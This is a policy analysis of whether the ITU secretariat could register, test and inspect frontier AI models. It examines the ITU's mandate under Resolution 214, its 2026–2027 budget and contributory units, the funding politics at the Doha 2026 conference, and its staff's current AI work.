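# The ITU secretariat's capacity to oversee frontier AI models

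## What the ITU secretariat is and what overseeing frontier AI would involve

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications, based in Geneva. Governments use it to share out radio frequencies and satellite orbits, to agree technical standards so that networks can connect, and to help poorer countries build networks. It is older than the UN. In CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, Anthony Rutkowski, principal of the firm Netmagic Associates, traces its origins to an 1850 meeting of telegraph operators in Vienna. After the 2026 session of its Council, the ITU (2026) counted 194 member states and more than 1,000 members from industry and academia.

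Some people who want binding international rules on AI propose the ITU to administer them. Under such rules, somebody would have to record the most capable models, test them, and check what their developers declare. Whether the ITU's permanent staff could take on this technical work depends first on what they are employed to do.

### Who decides and who serves

The ITU secretariat is the staff that serves the organization's members, who make the decisions. The members work in three Sectors. The Radiocommunication Sector (ITU-R) deals with spectrum and orbits, the Standardization Sector (ITU-T) with technical standards for networks, and the Development Sector (ITU-D) with help for developing countries. Each Sector has a staff office, called its Bureau, under an elected Director. A General Secretariat under the Secretary-General handles the business common to all three. The Bureaux and the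 General Secretariat together make up the secretariat.

The ITU's highest authority is the Plenipotentiary Conference, a meeting of all member states every four years. Under Article 8 of the ITU Constitution, the conference sets general policies, considers the Council's reports, and sets the basis of the budget and its financial limits. Delegates also elect the Secretary-General, the Deputy and the three Directors, and may amend the ITU's founding treaties, according to ITU's *Introduction to PP-26* (2025), a briefing for the 2026 conference. Between conferences, a Council of 48 member states governs the ITU. In May 2026 the Council approved an operational plan for 2027 that has no separate theme for AI. The plan's 43 outputs fall under five themes: spectrum and satellite orbits, international numbering, infrastructure and services, applications, and the "enabling environment".

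| Body | Who sits on it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Plenipotentiary Conference | All member states, every four years | Sets the mandate and financial limits, elects the top officials, may amend the treaties |
| Council | 48 member states | Approves two-year budgets and yearly plans, receives reports |
| Sector conferences and assemblies | Member states, with companies taking part | Set each Sector's programme; the radio conference also revises binding rules on spectrum |
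| Study groups | Experts whom members send and pay | Draft technical standards |
| Secretariat | Permanent paid staff | Carries out instructions, organizes meetings, publishes, runs projects, reports |

Standards come from the members too. Every four years, the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly chooses topics for the ITU-T study groups, which then write standards on them (ITU, 2024, foreword). The ITU calls these standards Recommendations, and they are voluntary unless a law or treaty adopts them. Companies play a large part in this work. A company that pays to join a Sector becomes a Sector Member, and under the ITU Constitution its representatives may chair meetings and help adopt Recommendations.

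At the end of a typical ITU resolution, the conference "instructs" the Secretary-General, the Directors or the Council to do certain things, and "invites" member states and companies to do others. Governments can therefore give the secretariat a new task by passing a resolution, but that resolution does not oblige a government to open its data centres or an AI developer to hand over a model.

Staff do not vote on any of this. Much of their work enables the members to meet and decide. For example, they taught delegates how to write proposals before the 2026 conference. ITU's *Virtual training on preparation of proposals for PP-26* (2026) covered drafting resolutions and using the online system to submit them. Radio is a partial exception because staff there process technical filings for satellite networks themselves.

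### The ITU's mandate on AI

ITU's main text on AI is Resolution 214, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022). The Plenipotentiary Conference adopted it in Bucharest, merging a proposal from the United States and Canada with one from European governments. It gives the ITU two tasks, both "within its mandate and core competencies". The first is to continue work on AI "related to telecommunications/ICTs", including studies, information-sharing and training on using AI to make networks more efficient. The second is to foster the networks and services on which people can deploy AI.

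The Secretary-General is accordingly instructed to coordinate the ITU's AI activities, work with other UN agencies, spread information and advice, particularly to developing countries, and report each year to the Council. The three Directors are to support their own Sectors' work. No paragraph assigns anyone at the ITU to test or register AI models or supervise their developers. The preamble also lists other bodies working on AI within their own mandates, including UNESCO and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, so the drafters did not treat AI in general as the ITU's responsibility.

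Resolution 101, which the standardization assembly adopted in New Delhi in October 2024, applies the same restriction to ITU-T, covering AI in support of telecommunications. Some governments wanted a wider mandate. The DNS Research Federation, a non-profit that follows these negotiations, reports that negotiators blocked attempts to instruct ITU-T to work on AI safety and trustworthiness and to create a new Council working group on AI. APT's *New Res (AI)*, a common proposal from the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity, a regional body, with a Chinese delegate as its lead, also sought a wider mandate. It called for standards work "to ensure Artificial Intelligence safety and trustworthiness in telecommunications/ICTs". Even this proposal was limited to writing standards for telecommunications.

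The Development Sector adopted its own AI resolution at its conference in Baku in November 2025. Egypt proposed the resolution, and its tasks are technical assistance and training, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*.

The staff have built a broad range of AI work on these texts. In ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin told the Council that an internal review had mapped more than 100 AI activities. The best known is AI for Good, a platform and annual summit in Geneva that the ITU runs with over 50 UN partners. The summit and a companion UN event drew more than 11,000 people in 2025. The report also covers courses on AI governance for officials, school clubs in five African countries, and over 470 AI standards and related publications, either published or in development.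 The ITU, UNESCO and the UN technology envoy's office form the joint secretariat of two UN processes, the International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN set the Dialogue's first meeting for July 2026 in Geneva.

A few activities in that report come close to oversight, but none involves ITU staff measuring a frontier model's abilities or checking a developer's claims about one. The UN AI Resource Hub is a searchable directory of more than 800 of the UN system's own AI projects. Study groups have written a standard on methods and metrics for monitoring machine learning, and are working on a benchmarking framework for generative AI in telecom networks. Both are guidance for other people to use when they take measurements. The AI for Good Sandbox gives researchers and innovators shared computing power, datasets and models to try out their own ideas.

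Members could change this at the Doha conference, held from 9 to 27 November 2026, where they had six proposals to revise Resolution 214 before them. Rutkowski judged five of them modest. These came from the African, Arab and European regional groups, from Australia, and from China, India and Viet Nam jointly. The sixth, from the United States, would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout, removed references to shared concerns, and prohibited ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026) reported that President Trump had announced the renaming in September and dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme".

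The outcome sounds closer to the modest proposals. ITU announced at the close that governments had reached "consensus on AI, digital resilience and lunar communications", according to the headline in its *Press Releases, Media Advisories and Statements* (2026). CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that the agreed priorities on AI are setting standards for security and interoperability and building technical expertise in developing countries. Of the 194 member states, 179 attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, the volume of decisions and resolutions.

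The ITU posted the provisional Final Acts on 27 November behind a login for authorized users, so the public cannot yet read what the conference did to Resolution 214. The conference probably did not give the ITU the task of testing or supervising models, though this is only an inference. Five of the six proposals were small amendments, according to Rutkowski, and the sixth aimed to narrow the ITU's role. A new supervisory power over AI developers would also have been the biggest news of the conference.

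### Registry, testing and inspection

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering medical questions and carrying out tasks on a computer. A model at the frontier this year may be ordinary the next, so anyone who oversees frontier models has to keep updating which models count.

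Oversight, in the sense that matters here, consists of three technical functions:

- A registry records models and their developers. When a company finishes training a large model, for instance, it files the model's name, the amount of compute (processing power) it used, the planned release date and a responsible contact. Registry staff check that the entry is complete and plausible.
- Testing measures a model: what it can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Testers might set a model a hundred break-in tasks on a sealed computer network and count how many it completes, then try to talk it past its own refusals.
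- Inspection checks, on site or from data, whether declarations are true. Suppose a company declares that a data centre holds 50,000 AI chips and has trained no unregistered model. Inspectors could count the chips and compare the site's electricity use with the company's account.

Registration, testing and inspection each leave gaps that the others help fill. A registry entry records only what the developer reports. A test result applies to the copy of the model that the testers received, which may differ from the one the developer runs in-house. An inspector can confirm that a cluster of chips exists without learning how dangerous the model trained on it is. A regime could still start with a registry alone, and that may be enough where developers have little to gain from a false entry. Rules that burden developers more need more inspection, because they give developers more reason to report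 falsely.

Registration, testing and inspection differ in purpose and in the staff they need. Registration is mostly record-keeping, but staff need enough expertise to notice an implausible entry. Testing requires a lot of compute and people who understand models nearly as well as those who build them. Inspectors need engineering skill and a legal right to enter sites, and they must be able to keep commercial and military secrets.

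Two other kinds of work fall outside these functions. One is the political work of deciding that a model is too dangerous to release, or punishing a company that hid one. In an organization like the ITU, member states would almost certainly keep such decisions for themselves. The other is writing standards, such as a common form for registry entries or an agreed method for a safety test. ITU study groups already write standards, which makes it easy to overestimate how close the ITU is to oversight. Even with a useful Recommendation on how to test a model, someone still has to run the test.

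### Why the ITU, and why capacity is a separate question

The ITU attracts proposals because nearly every state belongs to it, including the United States and China. Any UN member can join by acceding to its treaties, while the ITU Constitution requires other states to get approval from two-thirds of the membership. Bogdan-Martin emphasizes this breadth in her foreword to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), where she describes a "neutral, global platform" on which everyone has a seat. Member states can amend the ITU's treaties, so a new AI regime could build on existing agreements. The ITU also has long experience with technical rules that rival governments follow because their networks would not work otherwise.

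Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* makes the more tactical argument that standards bodies are where governance really happens when treaties are not an option, and that China understood this sooner than others. It cites Arnaud Taddei, who works for the technology company Broadcom and chairs the ITU's cybersecurity study group. Taddei laments that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. The argument is a good reason to take part in study groups, but it gives less support to the idea of the ITU as a supervisor, since influence over voluntary standards falls far short of a right to examine a company's model.

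Universal membership, too, has drawbacks as well as benefits. In *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), its main submission to the Doha conference, the United States asked for the ITU's Constitution and Convention to be left unchanged, on the ground that "more dynamic mechanisms" can alter policy more efficiently. A voluntary registry might need only a resolution, but compulsory inspection would almost certainly need states to bind themselves by treaty, because an ITU resolution can only invite them to cooperate.

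All of these arguments concern mandate, or whether the ITU has, or could get, the legal authority to oversee frontier AI. They don't address its capacity to do so. If a future conference instructed the Secretary-General to test every frontier model before release, the secretariat would have the authority but still have the same staff, computers and budget. Excellent testers would also be of little use without the right to see a model. Governments can settle a mandate in a three-week conference, but hiring specialists, buying compute and earning developers' trust take years.

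The secretariat's present role is much lighter than overseeing frontier AI would be, since its mandate is confined to AI in telecommunications and its work consists of summits, courses and standards. Even so, the Secretary-General told the Council in March 2026 that resources had to "keep pace" with the work and that the secretariat had asked for additional funding to sustain it.

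## Where the ITU's money comes from and how far it stretches

The secretariat pays for its work mainly from the ITU's regular budget, which the Council approves every two years. The budget for 2026 and 2027 is about 164 million Swiss francs (CHF) a year, and a franc is worth somewhat more than a US dollar. Member states contribute roughly 70 per cent, and most of the rest comes from companies, satellite operators and buyers of ITU publications. The ITU would have to fund any work on frontier AI from this budget, an increase in it, or a separate source.

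### How states pay

Governments choose how much to pay the ITU, whereas the United Nations bills each government mainly according to the size of its economy. Each government picks a class of contribution, meaning a number of contributory units or a fraction of one. The Plenipotentiary Conference sets the price of a unit. It also sets the total number of units for the coming period, based on the classes that states announce. The article of the ITU Constitution governing this total appears in *Preparations towards the ITU PP 26* (2025), a briefing from the Caribbean Telecommunications Union.

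The price is CHF 318,000 a year. In Resolution 1435, published as ITU's *Biennial budget of the Union for 2026-2027* (2025), the Council counted 355 23/24 units. The states' yearly contributions are therefore:

355 23/24 × CHF 318,000 = CHF 113,194,750, or about CHF 113.2 million

Estonia is in the quarter-unit class, so ITU billed it CHF 79,500 for 2026, a quarter of the unit price (ITU, 2025). The smallest class, a sixteenth of a unit, costs CHF 19,875. The United States pays 140 times as much as Estonia. The table shows some of the payments, calculated from the classes in ITU's *Contributory units* (2026).

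| Member state | Units | Yearly payment | Share of all states' contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35 | CHF 11.13 million | 9.8% |
| Japan | 30 | CHF 9.54 million | 8.4% |
| Germany | 25 | CHF 7.95 million | 7.0% |
| France | 21 | CHF 6.68 million | 5.9% |
| China | 20 | CHF 6.36 million | 5.6% |
| Italy, Russia (each) | 15 | CHF 4.77 million | 4.2% |
| India, South Korea, Switzerland, United Kingdom (each) | 10 | CHF 3.18 million | 2.8% |
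| Estonia | 1/4 | CHF 79,500 | 0.07% |
| Ethiopia | 1/16 | CHF 19,875 | 0.02% |

Member states choose how much they contribute, and China pays less than France, whose economy is several times smaller. The five largest payers provide 37 per cent of the states' money, while 119 of the 194 member states pay a quarter of a unit or less. Those 119 together contribute 19.5 units, slightly less than China alone. Since each state has one vote at the Plenipotentiary Conference, a majority could in principle give the secretariat an expensive task and pay almost none of the cost.

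### The 2026–2027 budget

The Council approved CHF 160.1 million for 2026 and CHF 167.1 million for 2027, a total of CHF 327.2 million. The second year costs more mainly because it includes a world radio conference.

| Income, 2026–2027 | CHF million |
|---|---|
| Member states | 226.4 |
| Sector Members | 28.2 |
| Associates and academic institutions | 5.2 |
| Sales of publications | 31.4 |
| Satellite filing fees | 29.0 |
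| Interest and other income | 10.2 |
| Net transfers to and from ITU funds | −3.1 |
| **Total** | **327.2** |

| Spending, 2026–2027 | CHF million |
|---|---|
| General Secretariat | 184.0 |
| Radiocommunication Sector | 63.6 |
| Development Sector | 57.6 |
| Standardization Sector | 28.0 |
| Global reduction | −6.0 |
| **Total** | **327.2** |

More than half of the spending goes through the General Secretariat. Its conferences and publications department costs CHF 41.7 million over the two years, and its information services department costs CHF 39.3 million. The Standardization Sector, which has produced most of the ITU's technical work on AI, has the smallest budget of the three Sectors, at about CHF 14 million a year.

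The "global reduction" is a cut that the Council made to total spending without specifying where it should fall. ITU's *Annual review of revenue and expenses of the implementation of the budget* (2026) explains it as the gap between the expenses the Council approved and the income the ITU could expect. The gap probably opened late. In ITU's *Draft biennial budget of the Union for 2026-2027* (2025), Secretary-General Bogdan-Martin had proposed spending CHF 333.2 million and counted on CHF 18 million a year from satellite filings. The final budget assumes only about CHF 14.5 million a year from them. Its spending lines still add up to CHF 333.2 million before the reduction, so the Council seems to have left those lines unchanged and told the secretariat to find the savings.

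By May 2026 the secretariat had found CHF 3 million, half of the savings it needed, by reducing staff travel and consultants' contracts, according to ITU's *Report by the Chair of the Standing Committee on Administration and Management* (2026), a record of the Council's discussions on money. The other half was to come from staffing and reorganization. The secretariat had few other places to cut, because staff costs made up more than 81.5 per cent of the draft budget and planned capital spending was under CHF 1 million.

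A 2 per cent reduction is not a crisis, and the ITU ran a surplus in 2025. It had planned to spend CHF 164.3 million, but it spent or set aside CHF 156.1 million and took in CHF 167.5 million, which left CHF 11.44 million, as Bogdan-Martin reported in ITU's *Allocations of savings achieved in 2025 budget implementation* (2026). That is as much as a 10 per cent rise in the contributory unit would bring in, but she described the gains as largely one-off or a matter of timing. They included higher interest income and favourable changes in the estimated cost of staff benefits. One councillor put the surplus down mainly to delayed recruitment and postponed work, and temporary savings of that kind cannot pay for permanent posts in a new function.

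### Would company fees compromise an overseer?

Sector Members pay CHF 63,600 a year per unit, a fifth of what states pay per unit. Associates, which take part on a narrower basis, pay CHF 10,600 in the radio and standardization Sectors and less in the development Sector. Together they provide CHF 32.6 million over two years, a tenth of the regular budget. If the ITU were to register, test or inspect AI companies' models, it would get some of its income from the companies it was checking.

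Any one company has very little financial leverage over the ITU. A Sector Member paying one full unit supplies about 0.04 per cent of a year's budget, and many Sector Members are telecom operators or equipment makers with no frontier model to protect. The United States alone pays nearly four-fifths as much as all Sector Members combined. If the ITU oversaw AI, financial pressure from a large government that wants to shield its own developers would be a bigger danger than pressure from companies.

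The Standardization Sector depends most on its Sector Members and Associates, who pay CHF 15.5 million over the two years, or 55 per cent of its planned spending. The figure is 22 per cent in the Radiocommunication Sector and about 5 per cent in the Development Sector. The 55 per cent figure somewhat overstates the dependence, because the Sector's budget leaves out a good deal of work that the General Secretariat does for standardization. Still, the staff office that knows most about AI standards has the strongest reason to keep companies happy.

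AI work also helps the ITU recruit paying members. The deputy to the standardization Director told the Council that about 20 new members had joined through AI for Good. Staff hired with the ITU's latest AI funding are also expected to seek sponsors for the platform. The standardization Bureau would then be seeking AI companies' support while checking their declarations. A separate unit with its own budget would reduce this conflict, though the Secretary-General and the elected Directors would still be responsible for the whole organization's income.

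Voluntary contributions are a greater risk than membership fees. In 2025 Sector Members gave CHF 4.3 million on top of their fees, according to ITU (2026), and organizations outside the membership gave another CHF 1.9 million. Fees follow a published scale and go into the common budget, but donors can choose which project to fund and can stop giving the next year. An evaluation team that depended on donations from AI developers would have a reason to avoid harsh findings.

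Taking money from companies need not disqualify an overseer. Drug regulators in the United States and Europe collect much of their income from the manufacturers they supervise, and the ITU charges satellite operators for processing their filings. A company that wants the service must pay these charges, so it cannot punish the regulator by withholding them. ITU membership fees lack that protection because a Sector Member can leave on six months' notice.

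### Twenty years at the same price

The contributory unit has stood at CHF 318,000 since 2006. In ITU's *Draft financial plan for 2028-2031* (2026), Bogdan-Martin calculated that consumer prices in Geneva rose by 10.5 per cent between January 2006 and January 2026. If the unit had risen at the same rate, it would now be CHF 351,400. She estimated that this would bring in an extra CHF 54.6 million over four years, which she considered enough to fund the ITU's priorities adequately.

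The ITU has little else to make up for the loss of about a tenth over two decades. Bogdan-Martin expected little or no growth in income for 2028 to 2031, while salary and health care costs would keep rising. Her draft plan allowed about CHF 647 million for the four years, or some CHF 323 million for each two-year budget. That is less than the CHF 327.2 million for 2026–2027, even before inflation. She concluded that the secretariat would have to shrink moderately.

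Meanwhile, members keep adding work. In the four years before the 2026 Council, three world conferences passed resolutions that they estimated would add more than CHF 15 million in total costs not covered by the financial plans. Article 34 of the ITU Convention deals with the financial effects of such decisions, but the Council still has no agreed method for estimating them. Several states doubt that a method could work for the radio conference, where proposals change a lot before adoption. Estimates can also turn out too high. After the 2025 development conference, the ITU put the cost of new resolutions at CHF 4.2 million, but the development Director later said his Bureau could absorb most of it, apart from money for regional initiatives.

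Members could hand AI oversight to the ITU by resolution without voting the money for it, as they have done with other tasks. The secretariat would then have to take staff from existing work or do very little oversight. Some of that existing work has legal deadlines. The radio Bureau, for example, has fallen far behind on some satellite filings, and councillors asked why a recruitment freeze should apply to it.

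The Doha conference was due to settle the plan for 2028 to 2031 in a revised Decision 5, which sets the unit and the spending limits. The Final Acts that would show the result are still behind a login, and *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists the agreed priorities but gives no budget figures. The unit has most likely stayed at CHF 318,000. Bogdan-Martin had indicated that she would propose no increase in Doha, according to ITU's *Methodology for review and revision of the contributory unit* (2026), and councillors in May welcomed another period without an increase.

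### What AI work gets

Stable funding for AI did not fit into the draft plan for 2028 to 2031. The other items left out were the cost of future conference decisions, some investment in computer systems, and part of the cost of keeping the ITU running while it builds a new headquarters. Bogdan-Martin wrote that an allocation for AI for Good and other AI mandates would have been suitable. Voluntary contributions currently meet most of the need, and the Council occasionally adds money from savings.

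Some of that money goes through an AI Fund, which the ITU set up in 2025 after the Council allocated resources to it. The Council used savings from 2024 for AI and for the first year of work on the standardization assembly's decisions. Neither the draft plan nor the 2026 savings paper gives the size of the fund. The next instalment was CHF 1 million of the 2025 surplus, which the Council gave to AI for Good in Resolution 1439, ITU's *Allocations of savings achieved in 2025 budget implementation* (2026). The Council set aside more than that for satellite filing systems, for corporate software, and for paying staff to leave.

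The CHF 1 million is to pay for 18 consultants and short-term project staff in 2026 and 2027. That is about CHF 56,000 each, which cannot cover two years of full-time work in Geneva. Their tasks include publicity, fundraising, support for the platform's software, work with other standards bodies, and technical guidance for developing countries, but none of them would test a model. The sum is 0.3 per cent of the two-year regular budget, though the ITU spends more than this on AI because regular staff also work on it.

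Even this drew questions in the Council, where several councillors considered a dedicated AI fund premature and wanted AI for Good to remain voluntarily funded. Others thought relying on donors did not match the ITU's ambitions and worried about the effect on developing countries. The Deputy Secretary-General defended the CHF 1 million as working capital to bridge gaps between yearly sponsorships without putting a lasting burden on the regular budget. The Council approved it but instructed the Secretary-General to report to the Doha conference on how to sustain the platform. States that argue over CHF 1 million for an AI summit and courses are unlikely to agree quickly on a much larger sum for supervising AI developers.

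### What a new function would add to the unit

If states were to pay for AI oversight through their ordinary contributions, the necessary increase would follow from a simple formula:

**Percentage rise in the unit = yearly cost of the function ÷ CHF 113.2 million × 100**

Each extra CHF 1 million a year adds about 0.9 per cent, or roughly CHF 2,800, to the contributory unit. A function costing CHF 10 million a year would raise the unit by 8.8 per cent, to about CHF 346,100. The United States would then pay about CHF 983,000 more a year, China CHF 562,000 and Estonia CHF 7,000. Governments spend such sums on much smaller matters, so the objection to paying would be more political than financial.

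The formula gives only the cost of the new function. Offsetting inflation since 2006 would require raising the unit by another 10.5 per cent, or about CHF 11.9 million a year from states, and there is a strong case for spending that money on existing programmes. To do both, a conference would need to raise the unit by about 19 per cent.

The formula also excludes company fees. If these stayed at a fixed proportion of the unit, they would rise with it, and the base would grow to CHF 129.9 million. Funding a CHF 10 million function would then require raising the unit by 7.7 per cent. Bogdan-Martin's figure of CHF 54.6 million in lost income matches this wider base. The narrower base is safer for planning, because companies that dislike a higher fee can leave.

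States can also respond to a higher price by contributing fewer units. Councillors pointed out in May 2026 that governments have the right to reduce their units by up to 15 per cent, so a higher price could bring in less money. After a 10 per cent rise, a state could keep its bill the same by giving up about 9 per cent of its units, which for the United States means going from 35 units to 32. The 15 per cent limit would prevent states from cancelling the whole increase only if the unit rose by more than 17.6 per cent, which corresponds to a function costing about CHF 20 million a year. Below that cost, the larger payers could avoid paying anything extra.

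Suppose that the conference raises the unit by 10 per cent, to CHF 349,800, in order to bring in CHF 11.3 million a year. The result depends on who stays in their class:

| What states do | Change in yearly income |
|---|---|
| All keep their present units | +CHF 11.3 million |
| The United States cuts its units by 15% | +CHF 9.5 million |
| The five largest payers cut theirs by 15% | +CHF 4.4 million |
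| All states cut theirs by 15% | −CHF 7.4 million |

The last case is extreme, and small payers could not follow it exactly because they move between whole classes. But the third case requires only five governments, and it would remove three-fifths of the money for the new function. Two of the five, the United States and China, are home to most developers of frontier models. A government that opposed international oversight of its companies could therefore reduce the oversight budget without leaving the ITU or winning a vote.

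The limited evidence from before Doha shows no widespread move to lower contribution classes. The ITU had asked all members to announce their provisional choices for 2028 to 2031 by the end of 2025, with the value of the unit unchanged. Only 42 replied. Germany, France, Italy, Russia, Saudi Arabia, India and the United Kingdom were among those keeping their present class. Venezuela was the only member to announce a cut, from half a unit to a quarter. The table of replies shows none from the United States, Japan or China, and the ITU treats the lack of a reply as a choice to keep the present class. These three countries contribute 85 units, almost a quarter of the total, so their final choices matter far more than most of the replies.

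Ecuador asked separately to move below a quarter of a unit because an internal armed conflict was straining its finances. The Convention reserves the two lowest classes for the least developed countries, which do not include Ecuador, but councillors supported a temporary exception for 2028 to 2031. The exception would cost the ITU at most CHF 59,625 a year. Some councillors were uneasy about the precedent because exceptions dating back to 1967 are still in force.

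States that wanted AI oversight could also choose to take on more units, without waiting for the price per unit to rise. About 31 extra units in total would bring in CHF 10 million a year. The money would go into the general budget, however, and the states would need the Council's agreement to spend it on AI. The secretariat has already written to governments encouraging them to raise their contributions, and few have replied.

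Some members do not pay what they owe. Arrears stood at CHF 37.3 million at the end of 2025, about a third of what states owe in a year, although the total also includes debts from companies and academic members. Arrears were 6 per cent lower than in 2018 but slightly higher than in 2024. Several councillors wanted stronger enforcement, while others asked for patience with developing countries in real difficulty. Salaries for a permanent inspectorate would be due every month, even if contributions arrived late.

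The secretariat has proposed inflation, better performance, and the cost of new mandates as grounds for raising the unit. The last would suit a new AI function best, but several councillors found it vague and hard to predict, and they sent the proposal back for more work. The secretariat intends any agreed method for the 2030 Plenipotentiary Conference, with changes in the unit taking effect from 2032. Until then, unless the Doha conference decided otherwise, money for AI oversight would have to come from savings, cuts to other work, extra units that states choose to take on, donors, or charges on AI developers.

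## The staff and their expertise in AI

The ITU spends more than four-fifths of its budget on staff, so what it can do depends largely on whom it employs. CEB's *Personnel Statistics* (2025), a yearly count by the UN system's coordinating board, lists 765 ITU staff with contracts of a year or more at the end of 2024. Of these, 501 are professionals, such as engineers, economists and translators, and 264 are General Service staff, the UN's term for locally recruited clerical and support workers. All but 66 of the 765 work at the Geneva headquarters. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has 2,545 staff.

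### How many posts, and where

The ITU's draft budget for 2026–2027 provided for 747 posts, 14 fewer than in the previous two years, and the number has fallen steadily since 2006. The ITU can probably afford to fill slightly fewer than 747, since the secretariat still has to save CHF 3 million through staffing and reorganization. Taking the whole sum from staff costs would mean about eight fewer posts for two years.

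The number of posts differs from the number of people because some posts are vacant and outside donors pay for some of the staff. Headcount seems to have grown slightly while budgeted posts declined. ITU's *Human Resources Reporting and Statistics* (2022) lists 729 staff at the end of 2021. The increase is approximate because the two counts use different rules and the UN board recalculated its figures for all years in October 2026, according to CEB's *Human Resources Statistics*. Donors account for much of the recent growth. ITU's *Progress Report on the Implementation of the Human Resources Transformation Plan* (2026) lists 20 new positions funded by outside money and 12 funded by the regular budget between the start of 2025 and February 2026.

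The same progress report gives no headcount by Bureau, which the ITU keeps in an online dashboard for staff and member governments. The budget allows a rough estimate. Dividing yearly staff costs by the number of posts gives the average cost of a post:

81.5% × CHF 333.2 million ÷ 2 years ÷ 747 posts ≈ CHF 182,000 a year

Dividing each office's staff costs by this average gives the approximate number of posts.

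| Office | Budget, 2026–2027 | Share spent on staff | Estimated posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Secretariat | CHF 184.0 million | 75.5% | 380 |
| Radiocommunication Bureau | CHF 63.6 million | 93% | 165 |
| Development Bureau | CHF 57.6 million | 83% | 130 |
| Standardization Bureau | CHF 28.0 million | 90% | 70 |

These numbers are only a guide, because staff costs also include short-term workers and some benefits for retired staff, and the average cost of a post must vary between offices. About half the staff work in the General Secretariat, whose tasks include interpretation, translation and text processing. Members capped spending on these language services at CHF 85 million for the four years to 2027. The Standardization Bureau has perhaps 70 people for all its subjects, including AI.

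The number of staff will probably fall further. To make the moderate cut in the ITU's draft plan for 2028 to 2031, the secretariat intends to hold vacancies open, move people between jobs, replace only some of the people who leave, and negotiate departures with staff. It has already run two rounds of voluntary departures. Fifteen people, about 2.5 per cent of regular staff, left in 2025 under the second round.

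These departures were partly meant to make room for people with different skills, so the ITU could in principle hire AI specialists while shrinking. Retirements should also make room. In December 2025 the ITU honoured 210 staff with more than 20 years of service, over a quarter of its headcount. But if the number of posts is fixed, each AI specialist would replace someone else, and members would have to accept less of the work that person did.

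### What the staff do on AI

In the 2025 review of the ITU's more than 100 AI activities, staff assessed each activity's priority, risk, funding and potential for growth, and considered whether to expand, keep or close it. The review also identified over 40 staff acting as "AI curators". The ITU's March 2026 report links this term to programming for AI for Good, so curators seem to help put together sessions and projects. Some may be engineers, but the title alone is not evidence that they are skilled in testing models.

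Most of the 100 activities fall into five kinds of work: convening, training, cataloguing, supporting standards, and small technical projects.

Much of the report covers the ITU's work bringing people together. Besides the summit, the staff run almost daily webinars and an online network of over 55,000 members that matches people with shared interests. The ITU and UNESCO provide the secretariat for a working group on AI that coordinates more than 60 UN bodies. Through this work the staff get to know AI researchers, companies and officials, whom an overseer would need to consult, but they don't learn to measure what a model can do.

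ITU's AI training is mostly for governments and beginners. The course "AI governance in practice" was first held in Geneva in October 2025, with participants from 33 countries. It covers AI concepts, ethics, cybersecurity and law, and participants draft five-year plans for their own governments. In Asia and the Pacific, workshops on AI technology and standards trained 253 people from 16 member states in 2025. Other courses teach the use of AI in telecommunications. These courses could prepare officials to work with an AI overseer, though training officials takes different skills from testing a model.

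Of the staff's current work, cataloguing is the most similar to running a registry. The staff coordinate the UN system's yearly list of AI projects, which grew from 406 entries in 2024 to 729 in 2025 and became the basis of the UN AI Resource Hub. The ITU and other standards bodies have also created a database of over 800 AI standards and technical publications. Staff therefore have experience collecting entries from many organizations and making them comparable. However, the contributors to these lists want people to find their work, whereas an AI developer may have reasons to leave information out of a registry.

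In standards work, the staff support the study groups, so much of the technical knowledge in ITU standards on AI comes from people employed elsewhere.

The technical projects are few and small, but they involve building things. Besides the AI for Good Sandbox, they include GENIE.AI, a generative AI system that anyone may inspect and adapt, meant as a model for governments that want to use AI in public services. The ITU coordinates the outside volunteers who develop it and uses it to try out standards and guidelines. An AI-based map shows where people live within range of a mobile signal and where emergency alerts would not get through. It has results for 33 countries so far. The staff have also built chatbots, including one that answers questions using the ITU's documents on telecom infrastructure.

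### Can anyone at the ITU test a frontier model?

The ITU secretariat's staff probably do not evaluate frontier AI models at present, at least not as part of their job. To evaluate a frontier model, testers have to devise tasks that reveal dangerous abilities, give the model suitable tools, get it to perform at its best, and judge the results over many attempts. The March 2026 report on AI mentions no unit or post for this work and no published results from it.

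This omission is fairly strong evidence that the secretariat had no team testing frontier models. The report came out of an organization-wide inventory and is detailed enough to include an advice service for small farmers in Lesotho. It also supported a request for more money. Such a team would have been one of the ITU's most impressive AI activities, so the secretariat would have had good reason to mention it.

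The ITU's human resources plan for 2026 and 2027, ITU (2026), lists AI and data analytics among the "critical capabilities" the organization needs to recruit and deploy. The AI training that the ITU reports for its staff is about using AI tools at work, with practical sessions on the AI assistant Copilot and self-paced courses for everyone. The ITU spends 0.3 per cent of staff costs on training, roughly CHF 400,000 a year or about CHF 550 per post, against a target of 3 per cent, although it also uses free courses and its own trainers. In 2025, 21 staff members received individual specialized or technical training. Training telecom engineers to evaluate frontier models would take far more than this.

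None of these documents lists the secretariat's employees, so an organization chart or vacancy notice could reveal an exception. The some 500 professionals may well include a few engineers or data scientists who have tested machine learning systems in earlier jobs or at university. They would be a useful start, but an overseer needs a team with the time, equipment and authority to test AI models.

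The best evidence that the ITU can do some model evaluation comes from health care. The ITU and the World Health Organization set up an expert group that designed a framework for benchmarking AI systems used to diagnose patients, sort them by urgency and choose treatments. According to the ITU's *Report on the Implementation of the Strategic Plan* (2026), the group used about CHF 600,000 in grants from Fondation Botnar to build open-source software that implements the framework. National health regulators may adapt the software to their needs. The grants also helped experts from poorer countries travel to meetings.

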